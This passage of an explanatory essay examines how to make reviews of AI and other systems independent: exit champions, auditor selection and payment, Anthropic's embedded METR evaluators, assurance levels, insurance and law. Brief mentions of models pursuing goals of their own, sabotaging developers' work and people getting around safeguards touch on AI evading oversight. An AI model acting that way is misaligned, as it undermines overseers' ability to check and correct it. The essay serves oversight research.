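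An exit champion also has a stake in the verdict, but an opposing one, because their standing depends on finding what the champion missed. Royer thought the exit champion should work on the project, since colleagues can easily dismiss an outsider's criticism as ill informed. But her evidence is two cases chosen in hindsight, and people rarely write about exit champions who killed a good product.

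It probably matters whether the exit champion really has doubts. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed improved a group's thinking more than one who had agreed to play devil's advocate. So the lending agency should look for a loan officer who distrusts the fraud model instead of assigning the role to whoever is free. This would take up some of that officer's time and lead to more arguments in meetings.

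Appointing an exit champion fails if that person works for the manager and would suffer for winning the argument. The champion may also become so committed to doubting the system that their judgment is no more accurate than a committed believer's. An exit champion is therefore more useful for raising objections than for giving the verdict.

### A new decision-maker

In a 1997 study, Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, the banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. This fits the laboratory research on escalation, since the new managers had no earlier decision to defend.

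New managers may also have written off loans because losses admitted in their first months reflect on their predecessors, while any later improvement reflects well on them. New loan officers at the bank in Argentina likewise suffered no career penalty for reporting bad news early. The California data therefore support the claim that newcomers admit more losses, but not the claim that they judge each loan more accurately. Trouble at a bank could also have caused both the departures and the write-offs.

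An organization that replaces its decision-maker also loses what that person knew. The change does little if the successor has the same stake in the verdict. For example, a new head of compliance at Australia's Department of Human Services would still have had to deliver the savings the government had put in its budget.

The timing of the replacement also matters. If a bad rating triggers it, people have a reason to avoid bad ratings, as some commercial lenders did. The Argentine bank's three-year rotation avoided this problem because the date didn't depend on how the loans were performing. An agency could similarly assign each AI system a new reviewer on a date it sets at launch.

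### Auditors who report to the board

Listed companies and banks usually have internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) considered how the companies building the most capable models could do the same in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found little sign that outside checks at these companies went beyond narrow technical questions to how the companies make decisions.

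Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the governance behind release decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it needs scarce experts and can delay releases, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance changes slowly and is cheaper to audit. In February, a governance auditor at Anthropic could have asked who wrote the survey of 16 employees and why only the five who gave alarming answers got a follow-up.

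A company must also decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit could come three releases late. More frequent audits take up more of the safety team's time.

The other two choices are who does the audit and what they can see. A company can use its own staff, hire an outside firm, or have an internal chief auditor bring in outside specialists. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk, but people outside the company have more reason to doubt their independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement, because the chief auditor can see everything and give each specialist only the access the job requires.

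The case for internal audit rests on auditing standards and reasoning, since there is no record yet of such audits preventing a bad release. The most obvious way internal audit can fail is if the board has the same stake as management. When a company's founders sit on the board and its employees hold shares, an auditor who delays a release may report to people who lose money from the delay, and may lose money too.

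Inspectors general in the US government are somewhat better placed because they report to Congress as well as to their agency head. The SBA's inspector general was able to say publicly that the agency's fraud model was high-impact while SBA managers still disagreed.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose 233 of 473 plants and changed these rules for them. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. They also had engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

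Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

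Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old results. But the plants received all the new rules at once, so the trial can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment or repeated measurements.

Repeated measurements would be the easiest part to copy. If the benefits office's manager had relabeled 6 errors as correct among 400 summaries, an independent reviewer who rechecked 80 summaries at random would have about a 74 percent chance of catching at least one. With 12 relabeled errors, the chance would be about 93 percent. In the invented example about reputation, a champion gained by hiding a fault only if the chance of exposure was below 74 percent, so rechecking one case in five could be enough to change what she does.

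A company that chooses its own auditor can also shop for a lenient one. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 30 percent chance of passing a certain unsafe system. The system passes 30 percent of the time if a regulator assigns one of them, but 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³) if the company can quietly try each in turn until one approves.

Gujarat's method has limits for AI. An engineer can repeat a smoke measurement within weeks, but nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a model might sabotage its developer's work. The regulator could also punish polluters, which gave the plants a reason to respond to truthful reports.

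### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's are called embedded evaluators.

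The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) sets out the terms in more detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six people from METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. It says that leaking the design would be especially damaging and that the design usually matters little to a risk assessment, though staff can approve exceptions. The six also may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

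Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow study needs, as decided by Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Findings without approval, minus redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what employees see, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as in tier 2 |

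In the upper two tiers, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Payment is harder to reconcile with that rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic was discussing pilots that nonprofit evaluators such as METR would partly fund themselves.

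Publication rights seem to have been the hardest part to negotiate. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised editorial independence in September. Its anonymous sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One safeguard under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This might protect secrets, but it would also discourage staff from confiding in the evaluators.

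### Can a guest be independent?

Critics doubt that evaluators can work beside a company's staff for months and still judge it severely. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks end up criticizing their friends. Law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Such access makes friendships with staff hard to avoid.

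Some of these ties existed before METR's team moved in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that METR shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that friendship may not be the main problem, since agents favored their clients whether or not they had met them, though months of working together might matter more than just having met. Having a side biased the agents. An embedded evaluator who sees the job as helping Anthropic write a better risk report could therefore be biased even without befriending the staff, and one who sees the job as informing the public may be less so.

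The critics' stronger objection is that the evaluator depends on the company for access. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic cites as a model, have legal authority to be in the bank. Anthropic invited METR, and Gyges points out that the company can withdraw the invitation. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the company and takes no fee.

Evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations, have written a standard called AEF-1 to protect their independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard cannot deal with the promise of future access, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. A rule barring the company from hiring an evaluator within, say, two years of the evaluation would deal with the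 job offers, but the evaluator would have to be able to afford it.

Money can also reach evaluators indirectly. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control. A rule that only bars dependence on the company might not cover such gifts, even though the donors' wealth may depend on how the company does. Disclosure at least lets readers discount the findings.

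Companies can also keep evidence from readers. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment. The terms let it remove any non-public information, which is broader than the fixed categories it announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

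METR's publications are the best reply to the critics. Anthropic had reported being below a warning threshold, but METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed it. In October, METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. 春夏冬 reports that METR agreed the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review and did neither.

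That record makes outright capture unlikely. It can't show whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have been even harsher, but such a reviewer would probably have had less access and might have missed the weaknesses METR found. The arrangement is better than an internal verdict alone but weaker than a bank examination. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes.

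### How much an audit can promise

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels to show this. At level 1, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

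They recommend level 1 for developers of the most capable models generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 than level 1, although one company's arrangement doesn't establish a standard.

The paper's other proposals address several of the critics' complaints. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Transluce and an AI insurance company, all of which could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to check the argument, but the proposed rules would also restrict the contributors' own organizations.

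### Insurers as judges

A government could give the evaluator a stake in being right instead of trying to remove its stake. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An auditor paid by the developer can lose a client by being strict, whereas an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect carefully and charge unsafe developers more.

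This should work best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to price and can be traced to the developer. It works less well for disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. The insurer would be reluctant to spend more than that on reducing the risk, even if the public would gain a hundred times as much. Insurers can also exclude AI from a policy, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow.

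### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is strictest about independence when an outside body has to certify a system. That body cannot have a financial interest in the company that makes the system. But for most uses the Act classes as high-risk, including screening job applicants, companies will be able to assess their own systems once the assessment requirements take effect.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. It asks them to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. Developers can skip the outside evaluation in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for checking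 their risk management and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Gomez and colleagues think internal auditors could do this.

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organizations to audit how they manage risk. AI Frontiers objects that under this and similar plans, developers would typically choose and pay whoever certifies them. Licensing would remove the worst auditors, but Gujarat's plants also had to use state-approved auditors. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five such organizations. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. A law could keep the private auditors but have the regulator assign them, with fees going through a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial.

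### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An accurate verdict is of little use if the company ignores it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that three companies' software for guessing gender from photographs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, still misclassified about 31 and 23 percent of those women, respectively.

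The comparison suggests that publicly naming a company can make it act, but it was not a randomized trial, and the three companies might have improved anyway. They were also responding to a single number that anyone could understand and that they could improve by collecting better data. A redacted finding about a model's behavior inside a company creates less pressure. Evaluators could maintain some pressure by publishing their recommendations and reporting a year later which ones the company had followed.

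### What insiders should still do

None of these remedies makes insiders unnecessary. Australian officials had legal advice against Robodebt years before a court case stopped it, and FDA employees noticed Elsa's invented studies before any outsider did. The developers of restorative justice conferences knew to check for harm to Aboriginal offenders, whereas independent evaluators had not made a similar check for the groups they studied. Insiders can also fix a fault the same day, while an outside auditor can only report it.

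The champion should therefore supply much of the evidence, but other people should decide what counts as safe and whether the system meets that standard. At the lending agency, the work could be divided like this:

| Task | The manager who championed the model | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
| List possible harms | Reports every fault she knows of | The office handling borrowers' appeals adds to the list |
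| Set the pass mark | Comments on what is achievable | The risk office decides before the test and publishes it |
| Choose the cases | Hands over the complete log | A reviewer draws a random sample, with extra complicated loans |
| Grade the results | Explains how the model reached disputed answers | Loan officers from another program grade them, and a third party rechecks some |
| Give the verdict | Corrects factual errors and can add a dissent | An official with no adoption target decides |
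| Repair faults | Directs the repair | The reviewer retests on new cases |

The manager could still hide a fault by leaving it off the first list. The agency can discourage this by treating a fault she reports before the test as a sign of care, and one she concealed as misconduct. In the reputation example, if admitting a fault hurt a champion's reputation only half as much, the break-even chance of exposure would fall from 74 to 37 percent.

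The official giving the verdict could also be too cautious. Someone with no adoption target has little to lose by rejecting a good model, which leaves borrowers waiting for slow manual reviews. The agency could ask the official to estimate in writing the harm a delay would cause and to reconsider a rejection after a fixed time. The manager's dissent would help, because she has every reason to point out what the public is missing.

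This would be too much for a small tool. If an office wants software to suggest titles for internal memos, a colleague could check 50 suggestions in an afternoon. The fraud model justifies a few weeks of other people's time because a mistake could leave borrowers spending months trying to clear their names. A developer of the most capable models needs a reviewer who is more independent than another department, since everyone in the company may gain from a release. The reviewer should come from outside, and the company should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss them.
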